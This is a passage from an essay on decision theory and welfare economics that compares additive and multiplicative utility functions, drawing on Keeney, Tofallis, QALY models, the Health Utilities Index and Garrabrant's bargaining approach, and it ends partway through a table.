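The condition treats a real change in pleasure like a change of unit, which makes it much more demanding than a rule about units alone. The number for pleasure doubles whether we halve the unit or the person gets twice as much pleasure. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit the economist Amartya Sen with this point and illustrate it with a choice between two policies. The first gives two people 40 and 70 units of well-being, and the second gives them 50 each. Someone who adds up well-being, but puts the worst-off first whenever anyone falls below a threshold of, say, 30, prefers the first policy. If everyone's well-being then falls by half, the first policy gives 20 and 35, the second gives 25 each, and the same person prefers the second.

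This person's values don't depend on the unit. If we halved it, they would write the threshold as 60 and make the same judgments. They still violate the condition, because the condition doesn't let them respond to a real fall in well-being. Similarly, someone who wants a minimum amount of mathematics before trading any of it for kittens violates the condition without being confused about units.

The linear sum also works in new units, as long as we adjust its weights to match. Choo and Wedley describe the weights in a sum as conversion factors for this reason. The theorem rules out the linear sum only if the weights must stay the same when the units change.

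As a claim about real amounts, the condition requires that equal percentage changes always trade at the same rate. If a person would accept half as much mathematics for twice as much pleasure when they have plenty of both, they must accept the same trade when they have almost none of either. One possible reason to expect this is Weber's law in psychology, according to which the smallest increase in a stimulus that people notice is roughly a fixed percentage of its current size. In *Psychophysical foundations of the Cobb–Douglas utility function*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2017) combine this law with the assumption that a person's ability to distinguish two amounts of one good doesn't depend on the other goods. They derive a weighted sum of logarithms, in which a good counts for more if people notice smaller percentage changes in it.

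Weighting goods by how small a change a person can notice might explain some shopping, but it is a poor guide to what is good. Suppose the smallest change someone can notice is 2 per cent in the number of kittens and 10 per cent in their mathematical knowledge. Doubling the number of kittens would then count nearly five times as much as doubling their mathematical knowledge. A person who trained their palate to detect smaller differences in coffee would have to give coffee a larger place in their life. Argenziano and Gilboa make no such ethical claim, and they call the resulting preferences "over-simplistic for many purposes".

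To say that there is twice as much friendship, we also need a scale with a true zero, which the linear sum does not need. According to Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice*, the standard way to construct such a scale is by concatenation. We would therefore have to explain how to add one amount of friendship to another before we could multiply friendship by anything else. The earlier doubts about concatenating well-being apply here too, though Nebel cites Brian Skyrms and Louis Narens as defending a scale of the right kind.

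### Ranking business schools

Freedom from units is most useful when people have numbers from several sources and no agreed rate of exchange between them. Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, discusses rankings of job candidates and universities, which are usually made by rescaling scores to make them comparable and then adding them. Two common methods divide each score by either the highest score or the total of all scores on that criterion. Tofallis shows that the choice of method can decide the winner. In the example below, the criteria have weights of 2/5 and 3/5, which become the exponents in the product.

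| Candidate | First score | Second score | Sum, dividing by the highest | Sum, dividing by the total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.524 | 4.66 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 0.644 | 0.476 | 3.48 |

Dividing the first scores by 9 or by 10 would scale both products by the same factor, so A's product would still be about a third larger.

In another of his examples, an employer scores five candidates on four criteria, divides each score by the highest on that criterion, and adds the results. The candidates rank A, B, C, D, E. When the employer drops D and E, who each did very badly on one criterion, and repeats the calculation, the ranking becomes C, B, A. Dropping them lowered the highest scores on two criteria, so the remaining scores on those criteria counted for more. If the employer had multiplied the original scores, the products for A, B and C would have been 252,000, 329,280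 and 387,500, with or without D and E.

Tofallis then turns to a published league table of British business schools that ranked them on student satisfaction, entry standards, research and graduates' prospects. The compilers standardised each criterion by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then added the results with equal weights. When Tofallis followed this method, the London School of Economics came seventh, not second as in the published table. The compilers explained that satisfaction scores were so close together that tiny differences had a large effect, so they had reduced the weight on that criterion. Tofallis instead multiplied the four raw scores for the 83 schools with complete data. Of the top 30 schools in the published table, 17 kept the same rank, and across all 83 schools, ranks differed by less than one place on average.

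Multiplying gave almost the same ranking as a more complicated method with a manual correction, probably because satisfaction, apart from one outlier, ranged only from 3.4 to 4.3 and so could raise one school's product above another's by at most 26 per cent. The agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct, since nobody has an independent measure of how good the schools are. Giving every criterion an exponent of 1 is also a judgment, because it makes a 10 per cent rise in satisfaction count as much as a 10 per cent rise in graduates' prospects. Scoring the satisfaction survey from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would change the percentage differences in satisfaction, and so how much they affect the product.

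Choo and Wedley correct such reversals by adjusting the weights. If we multiply the first weight in the table by 10/9 and the second by 11/8, dividing by the total gives 0.625 and 0.644 again. They recommend adding because, they argue, a conversion factor is easy to explain, while an exponent has no direct practical meaning. Their claim about exponents seems wrong, because Tofallis gives a simple interpretation in which an exponent of 3 means that a 1 per cent rise in a score raises the overall score by about 3 per cent. He agrees that different scales need different weights, but points out that people often choose weights without knowing what an analyst will do with them.

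Tofallis offers a test for someone who does know their own rates of exchange. If they would give up the same number of units of one good for one more unit of another across the whole range of amounts they might face, adding fits. If they would instead give up the same percentage of the first good for 1 per cent more of the second across that range, multiplying fits. If neither rate is constant, neither formula fits. For ethical values, this test is better than asking whether the units are arbitrary. The percentage rate would probably be constant more often over the range of lives people expect to lead than over every amount down to almost nothing.

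### Constant budget shares

A third argument starts from spending. A person whose preferences follow a weighted product spends a fixed share of their budget on each good. Conversely, if someone's budget shares never change with prices or income, their preferences follow a weighted product. *Classification of Budget-Invariant Monotonic Preferences* (1989) attributes to the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont the related question of whether weighted products are the only preferences with this kind of invariance.

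The case of fixed shares has a short proof if the utility function is smooth and always increases with each good. Suppose someone spends 3/6 of any budget on pleasure, 2/6 on kittens and 1/6 on mathematics. Take any combination of positive amounts, such as purchase A from the first table (four units of pleasure, 20 kittens and three units of mathematics). With $120, this person always spends $60 on pleasure, $40 on kittens and $20 on mathematics, so they would choose purchase A if pleasure cost $15 a unit, kittens $2 each and mathematics about $6.67 a unit.

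At a best purchase, the last dollar spent on each good adds the same amount of utility. Pleasure's price at purchase A is 7.5 times that of kittens, so the person must value a small extra amount of pleasure 7.5 times as much as the same extra amount of kittens. The weighted product gives the same rate, because 3*k*/2*p* is also 7.5. The same calculation works for any two goods and any other combination, so the person's rates of exchange match the product's everywhere. Tyson notes that two smooth utility functions with the same rates everywhere give the same ranking.

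The proof keeps the budget at $120, so only the prices need to vary. Showing that shares stay constant when income changes but prices don't would prove much less, because this is true of every utility function in the constant-elasticity family.

It is unclear whether anyone's ultimate values lead to fixed shares at every price. People who would give up mathematics if it cost $1,000,000 a unit don't have such values. Others may keep their shares fixed over the prices they have faced, but this supports a product only for the combinations they could have chosen at those prices. If mathematics has always cost between $10 and $40, we can't infer from their spending how they would value a ten-thousandth of a unit.

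Fixed shares can have other causes. A person might put a sixth of their income towards learning every year because a simple rule is easy to keep, without asking what the last dollar achieves. The three housemates who each cared about one good had fixed shares as a group, although none of them multiplied values.

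## Adding and multiplying when outcomes are uncertain

Someone who spends a fixed share of every budget on each good may be multiplying the goods or adding their logarithms, and no purchase at known prices will reveal which. A choice between gambles can. Suppose a person must pick one of two coin tosses:

- The **matched toss** gives 10 units of pleasure and 10 kittens on heads, and one of each on tails.
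- The **split toss** gives 10 units of pleasure and one kitten on heads, and one unit of pleasure and 10 kittens on tails.

Here is the expected utility of each toss under four utility functions, with *p* for pleasure and *k* for kittens.

| Utility function | Matched toss | Split toss | Better toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* + *k* | 11 | 11 | Equal |
| ln *p* + ln *k* | 2.30 | 2.30 | Equal |
| *p* × *k* | 50.5 | 10 | Matched |
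| −1/(*p* × *k*) | −0.505 | −0.1 | Split |

When the values are multiplied, the matched toss has a utility of 100 on heads and 1 on tails, for an average of 50.5. The split toss has a utility of 10 either way.

The last three functions rank all guaranteed combinations of positive amounts identically, but each ranks the tosses differently. People seem able to disagree about the tosses without being confused. Someone who agrees with Moore that good things improve each other may want the large amounts to arrive together. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a life with little of every good will choose the split toss, which always includes 10 of something.

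### When only the odds for each good matter

Both tosses offer an even chance of 10 units of pleasure or one, and an even chance of 10 kittens or one. They differ only in which amounts come together. If a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same odds for each amount of each good, their utility function must be additive. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) credits this condition to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who introduced it in 1965 and called it marginality.

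The proof for two goods takes only a few lines. Pick any starting level of each good, write it as 0, and give the combination (0, 0) a utility of 0. Now compare an even chance of (*x*, *y*) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (*x*, 0) or (0, *y*). Each good has the same odds in both lotteries, so their expected utilities must be equal:

U(*x*, *y*) + U(0, 0) = U(*x*, 0) + U(0, *y*).

Since U(0, 0) is zero, the utility of any combination is a function of *x* plus a function of *y*. These functions can have any shape, so the condition allows both the linear sum, with which a buyer chooses only one good, and the sum of square roots, with which a buyer chooses several.

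People can test the condition on themselves by imagining a pair of gambles, such as this pair about health from Miyamoto and colleagues. The first is an even chance of one year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The second is an even chance of one year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. Both gambles give the same odds for length of life and the same odds for health, but most of us would surely choose the gamble in which the long life is healthy. Someone with that preference can't be adding a value for length of life to a value for health, whatever those values are.

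### Utility independence

A weaker condition, **utility independence**, allows both sums and products. A good is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among lotteries over that good don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Suppose someone with ten kittens prefers two guaranteed units of pleasure to a coin toss between one unit and four. If pleasure is utility independent of kittens, they must have the same preference with one kitten or a hundred.

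This is more demanding than the separability condition for guaranteed outcomes. As Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, a guaranteed outcome is just a lottery with one possible result, so utility independence covers guaranteed outcomes and much else. For example, the function

U = 1 − e^(−*pk*/10)

ranks guaranteed combinations exactly as the product *p* × *k* does. But with one kitten, two guaranteed units of pleasure have a utility of 0.18 and the coin toss averages 0.21, while with ten kittens the figures are 0.86 and 0.81. The person gambles when they have one kitten and plays safe when they have ten. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, discusses a similar function for health and consumption, under which people become more cautious about money as their health improves.

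Ralph Keeney worked out what utility independence implies for two goods in a paper adapted from his doctoral thesis. If each good is utility independent of the other, Keeney (1971) shows in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, then

U(*x*, *y*) = U(*x*, 0) + U(0, *y*) + *K* × U(*x*, 0) × U(0, *y*),

where *K* is a constant and (0, 0) again has a utility of zero.

The proof uses the fact that a utility function for lotteries is unique except for its unit and its starting point. If the number of kittens doesn't affect choices among gambles on pleasure, it can change only the unit and the starting point of the utility of pleasure. We can therefore write

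U(*x*, *y*) = U(0, *y*) + *g*(*y*) × U(*x*, 0),

where *g*(*y*) is the change of unit. The same reasoning for kittens gives

U(*x*, *y*) = U(*x*, 0) + *h*(*x*) × U(0, *y*).

If we set the two right-hand sides equal and rearrange, we get

(*g*(*y*) − 1) / U(0, *y*) = (*h*(*x*) − 1) / U(*x*, 0).

The left side depends only on kittens and the right side only on pleasure, so they can be equal for every combination only if both equal the same constant, *K*. So *g*(*y*) is 1 + *K* × U(0, *y*), and putting this into the first equation gives Keeney's formula, which is additive if *K* is zero.

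### Keeney's theorem for many goods

With more goods, it might seem that we would have to check a huge number of conditions, one for every group of goods. Keeney's 1974 theorem, in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, needs only as many assumptions as there are goods, and each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two goods or lotteries over one. For pleasure, kittens and mathematics, three are enough:

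- The rate at which the person trades pleasure for kittens doesn't depend on mathematics.
- The rate at which they trade pleasure for mathematics doesn't depend on kittens.
- Their choices among gambles on pleasure don't depend on kittens or mathematics.

The utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative. In the multiplicative case it has the form

1 + *K*U = (1 + *Kau*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *Kbu*<sub>2</sub>)(1 + *Kcu*<sub>3</sub>).

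Here *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub> are separate utility functions for the three goods, each running from 0 at the good's worst level to 1 at its best. The **scaling constants** *a*, *b* and *c* are the utilities of having the first, second and third good, respectively, at its best level and the other two at their worst.

The theorem makes it practical to measure someone's utility function. Abbas explains that if we know only that each good on its own is utility independent of the rest, the formula can need a separate weight for every combination of goods, or seven weights for three goods and 255 for eight. Keeney's form needs only one weight per good, and *K* can then be calculated by setting the utility of the best possible outcome to 1. Keeney applied the theorem to a six-criterion decision about Mexico City's airports.

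### What "multiplicative" means

Decision analysts call this form multiplicative, but it is usually not a pure product. Take two goods with scaling constants of 0.4 each. When both are at their best, their separate contributions add up to only 0.8. The utility of that outcome must be 1, so an interaction between the goods has to supply the other 0.2:

*u* = 0.4*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.4*u*<sub>2</sub> + 0.2*u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>.

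This does come from multiplying, since it is the same as

1 + 1.25*u* = (1 + 0.5*u*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + 0.5*u*<sub>2</sub>).

But multiplying out the brackets gives each good its own term, so a person with the best level of pleasure and the worst level of kittens still has a utility of 0.4. If the separate utilities are straight lines, the formula resembles Bergstrom's (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*), under which someone with a small budget may buy only one good. Utility independence therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will keep some of every good.

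We can find a person's scaling constant for pleasure by offering them a choice. One option guarantees the best level of pleasure and the worst level of kittens. The other is a gamble that gives the best level of both if they win and the worst level of both if they lose. If they find the options equally good when the chance of winning is 40 per cent, their constant is 0.4. If their utility is a pure product, the constant is zero, and they would give up the guaranteed pleasure for any chance of winning, even one in a billion.

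The constants also determine the choice between matched and split tosses. Suppose the large amounts are the best levels and the small amounts the worst. A matched toss then has an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the constants are. A split toss has an expected utility of 0.4 if both constants are 0.4, and 0.7 if both are 0.7. In the second case the interaction term is −0.4*u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>, so each good partly replaces the other. If the constants add up to 1, the utility function is additive and the person is indifferent between the tosses.

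### What a pure product needs

To remove the separate terms, we need the **zero condition**, which says that when one good is at its worst level, the levels of the others make no difference. Bossert and Peters (1998) prove in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* that utility independence and a version of this condition give a pure product. With two goods, only one of them has to satisfy both conditions. For example, if pleasure is utility independent of kittens, and having no pleasure is the worst possible outcome however many kittens there are, we don't have to assume anything about gambles on kittens.

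To see why, suppose the best level of both goods has a utility of 1 and any outcome without pleasure has a utility of 0. Suppose also that moderate pleasure with the best level of kittens has a utility of 0.6, and the best level of pleasure with a few kittens has a utility of 0.5. What is the utility of moderate pleasure with a few kittens?

With the best level of kittens, moderate pleasure is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best pleasure and a 40 per cent chance of none. By utility independence, the same is true with only a few kittens. The best pleasure then has a utility of 0.5, and having no pleasure still has a utility of 0. The answer is therefore

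0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3,

which is just 0.6 × 0.5. Without the zero condition, the 0.4 would multiply some other number and there would be a sum left over. The general formula is

U(*x*, *y*) = U(*x*, best) × U(best, *y*).

With more goods, Bossert and Peters separate out one factor at a time until a single good is left. That good is already a factor, so it needs no conditions of its own.

Neither condition is enough alone. The function with constants of 0.4 has utility independence but fails the zero condition. Abbas gives an example that meets the zero condition but lacks utility independence, in which a cancer patient who cares about quality of life and consumption chooses between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Both goods are essential, because if either is at its minimum, the outcome is as bad as possible. With perfect quality of life, this patient is indifferent between $500,000 of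 consumption for certain and an even chance of $1 million or nothing. If we apply Abbas's formula with quality of life at half its maximum, the guaranteed $500,000 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.30. The patient's attitude to financial risk depends on their health, so their utility isn't a product of one function for each good.

The theorem also doesn't determine the shape of the curve for each good. For example, the function (1 − e^(−*x*))(1 − e^(−*y*)) satisfies both conditions, and a person who maximizes it will always buy some of each good if they can, but their budget shares will vary with prices and income. To get powers of the amounts, as in *p*³ × *k*² × *m*, we need a further assumption, such as the proportional effects in the previous section. The zero condition must also be true of the goods in question, and for kittens and mathematics that is an ethical claim.

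### Length and quality of life

For health, the zero condition is uncontroversial. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying the length of a life by a number for its quality. Ten years at a quality of 0.5 count as much as five years in perfect health.

Miyamoto and colleagues derive this formula from two assumptions. The first, called the zero condition, is that living for zero years in good health is the same as living for zero years in bad health, so nobody could prefer one to the other. The second is that people are risk neutral about length of life, meaning that in any given state of health they care only about the average number of years a gamble offers.

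Risk neutrality makes the graph of utility against years a straight line for each state of health. The lines all meet at zero years because of the zero condition, and we can give that point a utility of zero. Utility is then the number of years multiplied by the line's slope, which is the quality of the state. If excellent health has a quality of 1 and poor health 0.4, the gamble that pairs the long life with excellent health averages 12.7 QALYs. The gamble that pairs the long life with poor health averages 5.5.

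Risk neutrality is unrealistic, as Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge. Many people would prefer ten guaranteed years to an even chance of 20 years or immediate death. We can replace risk neutrality with the weaker assumption that people take the same gambles on length of life in every state of health, except states exactly as good as death, in which length makes no difference. Utility is then quality multiplied by a curved function of length. The weaker assumption also allows states worse than death, in which quality is negative and people prefer fewer years. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models*, finds that the zero condition is just as useful in rank-dependent theories, in which the weight people give an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes.

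Even the weaker assumption sometimes fails. A patient once told one of the researchers that his health was almost intolerable but that he wanted to live for at least five more years to see his son graduate from high school. Each extra year may make his life better until the graduation and worse after it. In good health he would presumably want all the years he could get, so no single curve for length of life fits both states of health. Other patients will give up some time for better health when they expect to live longer, but refuse to give up any when they expect to live only briefly. The QALY formula instead implies that someone willing to give up a tenth of a long life for better health would also give up a tenth of a short one.

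So even where the zero condition is certain, multiplying is only an approximation. The health case also gives little support for multiplying the values of other goods, because zero years in good health is the same outcome as zero years in bad health, while a life with mathematics and no kittens is plainly different from a life with neither.

### The Health Utilities Index

Researchers have also used a multiplicative formula to measure the quality of a person's health. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 covers vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. A questionnaire places the person at one of five or six levels on each, and each level has a score. The SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025), a summary for clinicians, gives the formula as

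*u* = 1.371 × (the product of the eight scores) − 0.371.

On this scale, perfect health is 1 and death is 0. Anyone without a problem scores 1 on all eight, so the formula gives 1.371 − 0.371 = 1. Some states are rated worse than death, and the worst possible state scores about −0.36, according to *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree with Health Utilities Index utilities?*

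That figure also shows that the index doesn't make any one aspect of health essential. For the total to be −0.36 when everything is at its worst, the eight scores must multiply to about 0.008, so they average roughly 0.55. A score of zero on any of them would have brought the total down to −0.371.

This is Keeney's form again, applied to losses of health. If we write *L* for the loss from perfect health, 1 − *u*, then

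1 − *L*/1.371 = the product of the eight scores.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of a person's health problems has a score of 0.6.

| Number of problems | Product of scores | Index | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.07 | 0.20 |

A second health problem lowers the score less than the first, and a third lowers it less still. Adding the losses instead would have given someone with three problems a score of −0.65. But the formula also implies that curing one problem does almost three times as much good for an otherwise healthy person as for someone who has two others. Whether a health service should accept this is largely a value judgment.

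*Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) bases the formula on the preferences of a random sample of people aged 16 or over in Hamilton, Ontario. Respondents rated states of health on a scale called the Feeling Thermometer. They also used a Chance Board to answer standard gambles, in which a person compares having one state of health for certain with a gamble between a better state and a worse one. The researchers estimated the formula from one survey and tested it on a separate one. For 73 states of health, the formula's predictions and people's direct answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues, 2020) presents a multiplicative version for Japan.

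An agreement of 0.88 is good evidence that the formula predicts how people value states of health, but weaker evidence that people multiply, because a sum with suitable curves might predict many of the same answers. The researchers also calculated most of the gamble utilities behind the index by raising ratings to a power, rather than measuring them from actual choices between gambles.

### Utility with no upper or lower limit

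In most of these examples, utility has a lowest possible value. Fishburn and Keeney proved in 1975, in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, that a utility function of this family with neither an upper nor a lower limit is either additive or reverses some preferences. Multiplying would then make more of a good better in some circumstances and worse in others.

We can see why from the formula for two goods,

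1 + *K*U = (1 + *Kau*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *Kbu*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose that *K* is positive and that more of each good is always better. An improvement in one good raises utility only if the other good's bracket is positive, so both brackets must always be positive. Their product is then positive too, so U has a lower limit of −1/*K*, which it never reaches. With constants of 0.4, for example, *K* is 1.25, and utility stays above −0.8 however bad the outcome. If *K* is negative, the same argument gives an upper limit. Utility can be unlimited in both directions only if *K* is zero, which makes the function additive, or if a bracket can become negative, which reverses a preference.

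This argument supports adding for anyone who believes that outcomes can be good or bad without limit and that more pleasure always makes things better. It has less force against the weighted product of pleasure, kittens and mathematics, because zero is a natural lower limit for quantities such as the number of kittens. A reversal also isn't always a mistake. A longer life is worse in a state of health worse than death, and on Kant's alleged view, more happiness is worse in a vicious person.

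### Averaging before or after multiplying

A fair coin toss gives 10 units of pleasure and no kittens on heads, and 10 kittens and no pleasure on tails. Multiplying the two goods within each outcome and then averaging the results gives the **expected product**, which is zero because each outcome lacks one of the goods. Averaging each good first gives five units of pleasure and five kittens, and multiplying those averages gives the **product of expectations**, which is 25.

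The expected product equals the product of expectations when the goods vary independently, as Keeney noted in his 1971 paper. If one coin decided the pleasure and another the kittens, there would be four equally likely outcomes, with products of 100, 0, 0 and 0, so the expected product would also be 25. When one coin decides both, the expected product is larger than the product of expectations if large amounts of the two goods tend to occur together, and smaller if a large amount of one tends to occur with a small amount of the other. For the matched and split tosses at the start, the product of expectations is 5.5 × 5.5, or 30.25, in both cases, while the expected product is 50.5 for the matched toss and 10 for the split toss.

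The expected value of a product is easy to mix up with the product of expected values. After deriving their product, Bossert and Peters write the utility of any lottery as the product of the utilities of its separate lotteries for each good. This is correct only if the goods vary independently. For the toss between pleasure and kittens, their formula would give 25, but the expected utility is zero.

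Maximizing the expected product satisfies all the axioms of expected utility, with *p* × *k* as the utility function, but maximizing the product of expectations violates at least one of them. Someone who maximizes the product of expectations cares only about the odds for each good separately, as a person who adds does, but no additive utility function describes their choices. So Fishburn's condition leads to a sum only for people who maximize expected utility.

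### Bargaining between parts of a person

Garrabrant defends a method of the second kind. His geometric rationality includes Nash bargaining, which multiplies the parties' gains. When the result is uncertain, it multiplies their expected gains, so the averaging comes before the multiplying. Garrabrant applies this to a single person whose values conflict, treating each value as a party to the bargain.

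Suppose one part of a person cares only about pleasure, another cares only about kittens, and both get nothing if they can't agree. A guaranteed 10 units of pleasure and no kittens scores 10 × 0 = 0, and so does the reverse. A coin toss between the two gives each part an expected gain of 5, so it scores 5 × 5 = 25. Together, the two parts therefore strictly prefer the toss to either of its outcomes.

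Someone who maximizes expected utility cannot prefer the toss to every one of its possible outcomes. Expected utility is an average of the outcomes' utilities, and an average is never higher than the highest number in it.

The axiom that fails is independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred. Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They will move there if he gets the job, so they have to decide where to live if he doesn't.

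The figures below are invented. California is worth 10 to Bob and 2 to Alice.

| Plan | Bob's expected gain | Alice's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 9.2 | 2 | 18.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |

Boston is better than Atlanta without California, but Atlanta is better once an 80 per cent chance of California is added to both options. Bob already benefits from the chance of a job, so the couple choose Atlanta, Alice's preferred city, if the job falls through.

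The usual objection is that people who violate independence can lose money for nothing. If the job falls through and the couple recalculate, Boston scores 12 and Atlanta 10, so they would pay a small fee to abandon the plan they had just chosen. Garrabrant answers that they would stick to the plan instead, because Bob had his chance of California and that made the bargain fair. This avoids the loss, but only by making the couple's choice of city depend on a job that no longer exists.

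A critic could instead keep the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Living in Atlanta after Bob has had a good chance at the job he wanted may be a different outcome from living in Atlanta without his having had that chance. If the couple value fairness, an ordinary utility function can assign these outcomes different utilities. This reply has the same weakness as Schwarz's defence of adding, since we could explain away almost any violation of the axiom by including another detail in the outcomes.

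The bargaining approach is also less convincing for one person than for a couple. Alice can complain if every decision goes Bob's way, but it is much less clear that decisions favoring a person's fondness for pleasure can be unfair to their fondness for kittens. Garrabrant also recommends Kelly betting, which doesn't depend on rejecting independence. Kelly betting chooses the size of a bet to maximize the average logarithm of wealth. As long as wealth stays above zero, this is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithm as the utility function.

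Bargaining of this kind can also produce the specialisation that worried the layman. The two parts would turn down a guaranteed four units of pleasure and four kittens, which scores 16, in favour of the coin toss, which scores 25 but always leaves the person with one good and none of the other. A person who maximized the expected product would take the guaranteed mixture, because its utility is 16 and the toss's is zero.

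Garrabrant discusses a similar difficulty, in which part of a person wants to save the world and has two thirds of the bargaining power, while the rest wants to play video games. The person might be in any of five equally likely situations, in which an hour of work does one, two, three, four or five units of good. If a single part bargains for video games in all five, the best agreement is to play all the time in the two situations where work does the least good and work all the time in the other three, so the person never does both in the same situation. Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, because the wish to play games is a wish to play them in whatever situation one is actually in. He therefore divides the game-playing part into five, one for each situation, with equal shares of its power. The person then does no work in the situation where an hour does one unit of good, but works 1/2,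 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in the other four, respectively, and plays games for the rest.

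## What happens when one good is absent or negative

Someone who maximizes the expected product sees no value in a coin toss that gives either pleasure or kittens but never both. Multiplying also gives results that are hard to accept when nothing is uncertain. Under the weighted product, a person with 600 units of pleasure, 400 kittens and no mathematics has a utility of zero, the same as a person with one kitten and nothing else or a person with nothing at all.

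### Lives that tie at zero

These ties are the main objection to multiplying values. If the first person lost all 400 kittens, their utility would still be zero, so the loss wouldn't count. Someone who could never learn any mathematics would have no reason to prefer a pleasant day to a dull one.

We could break the ties by multiplying only the goods each person has. That would rank the person with 400 kittens above the person with one. But a life with a thousandth of a unit of every good has a utility above zero under the weighted product, so it would still rank above both.

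A defender can accept all this for goods that are essential, such as length of life. To test whether knowledge is also essential, we can imagine a life without any knowledge and ask whether more pleasure would improve it.

Suppose a creature enjoys warmth, food and company but never knows or understands anything, and we could double its pleasure without harming anyone. If value is pleasure multiplied by knowledge, doubling its pleasure would do no good, because its knowledge is zero. Most people who have looked after a baby would probably disagree. A defender of multiplication might answer that even a baby knows something, so its knowledge isn't zero. But then an hour of the same delight is worth 100 times as much for an adult who knows 100 times as much as the baby, which is about as hard to believe.

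It is much less clear whether learning another science would improve the life of a scholar who has mastered several but has never enjoyed anything, including finding things out. Sarch thought that a life of achievement without enjoyment would have some value, but someone could reasonably think that knowledge doesn't benefit a person who takes no satisfaction in it.

People who give different answers in the two cases can use a formula such as

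U = *p* × (1 + *n*),

where *p* is pleasure and *n* is knowledge. The scholar's life then has a value of zero, while the happy creature's has a value of *p*. Knowledge improves any life that contains pleasure, but only pleasure is essential. Anyone who uses a pure product has to defend treating each good as essential.

### Moving the zero

Whether a good is missing depends on where its scale starts. Suppose one life has four units of each of two goods, written (4, 4), and another has one unit of the first and nine of the second, written (1, 9). The first life has the higher product, 16 against 9. But if we move the zero point of both scales down by ten units, the lives become (14, 14) and (11, 19), and the second has the higher product, 209 against 196.

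If we lower the zero by 3.5 units, (1, 9) and (4, 4) have the same product, 56.25, and if we lower it further, the product ranks (1, 9) higher instead of (4, 4). The linear sum favours (1, 9) wherever we put the zero, by 10 to 8 on the original scale and by 30 to 28 when the zero is 10 units lower.

If we lower both zeros by *c*, the product becomes

(*x* + *c*)(*y* + *c*) = *xy* + *c*(*x* + *y*) + *c*².

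The last term is the same for every life. When *c* is large, the middle term determines almost every comparison, so the product ranks lives nearly as the linear sum does. Lowering the zeros can also lead to specialisation again, as (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) did on a small budget. At prices of $1 and $10 a unit, a person whose zeros are ten units lower would spend their first $90 only on the cheaper good. A recommendation to multiply values therefore doesn't determine what to buy unless it also specifies where each scale starts.

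Having no friends is a natural zero for friendship if we only count friends, but people also care about how close and loyal their friends are. A scale of closeness might run from devoted friends through strangers to enemies, and it isn't obvious which of these should be the true zero. Beauty raises the same problem. We could give zero to a blank wall, which is neither beautiful nor ugly, or to the ugliest thing anyone could see.

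The neutral level of a good doesn't meet the zero condition that Bossert and Peters use to derive a product, even though it seems the obvious choice for zero. Under that condition, a person with zero of one good doesn't care how much they have of the others. A person who saw only blank walls would presumably still care whether they were in pain. If so, a blank wall can't be the zero of beauty for them, and perhaps no level of ugliness would make them stop caring about everything else.

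Bossert and Peters also let the worst level differ from one person to another. The zero would then depend on each person's preferences, and we could look for it by asking about trade-offs. At (1, 9), someone who multiplies from the original zero would give up the second good at a rate of nine units for each unit of the first. Someone whose zero is ten units lower for both goods would give up only about 1.7. This method works only if we already know that the person multiplies. If each good has its own zero, we would also need answers from more than one starting point.

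### When two bads make a good

Some goods have opposites, as pleasure has pain and friendship has enmity. If we write these as negative amounts, multiplying ranks a life with −3 pleasure and −4 friendship (a product of 12) above a life with 3 of each (a product of 9). Relieving some of the pain, so that −3 becomes −2, would lower the product from 12 to 8.

Multiplying values also causes trouble when only one of them is negative. Suppose a person's life has a value of −3 for pain and 4 for friendship, which gives a product of −12. If the friendships doubled in value and the pain stayed the same, the product would fall to −24, which implies that better friendships would make the person worse off.

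These reversals might be right in one case. If we count vice as negative virtue, multiplying happiness by virtue implies Kant's alleged view that a vicious person's happiness is bad. It also implies that a vicious person's misery is good, which some people believe. But a miserable villain at (−3, −3) then has the same value as a happy saint at (3, 3), which far fewer people would accept.

We can try to repair the product in several ways. The table applies four repairs to the same lives.

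| Formula | (4, 4) | (9, 0) | (−3, 4) | (−3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 16 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
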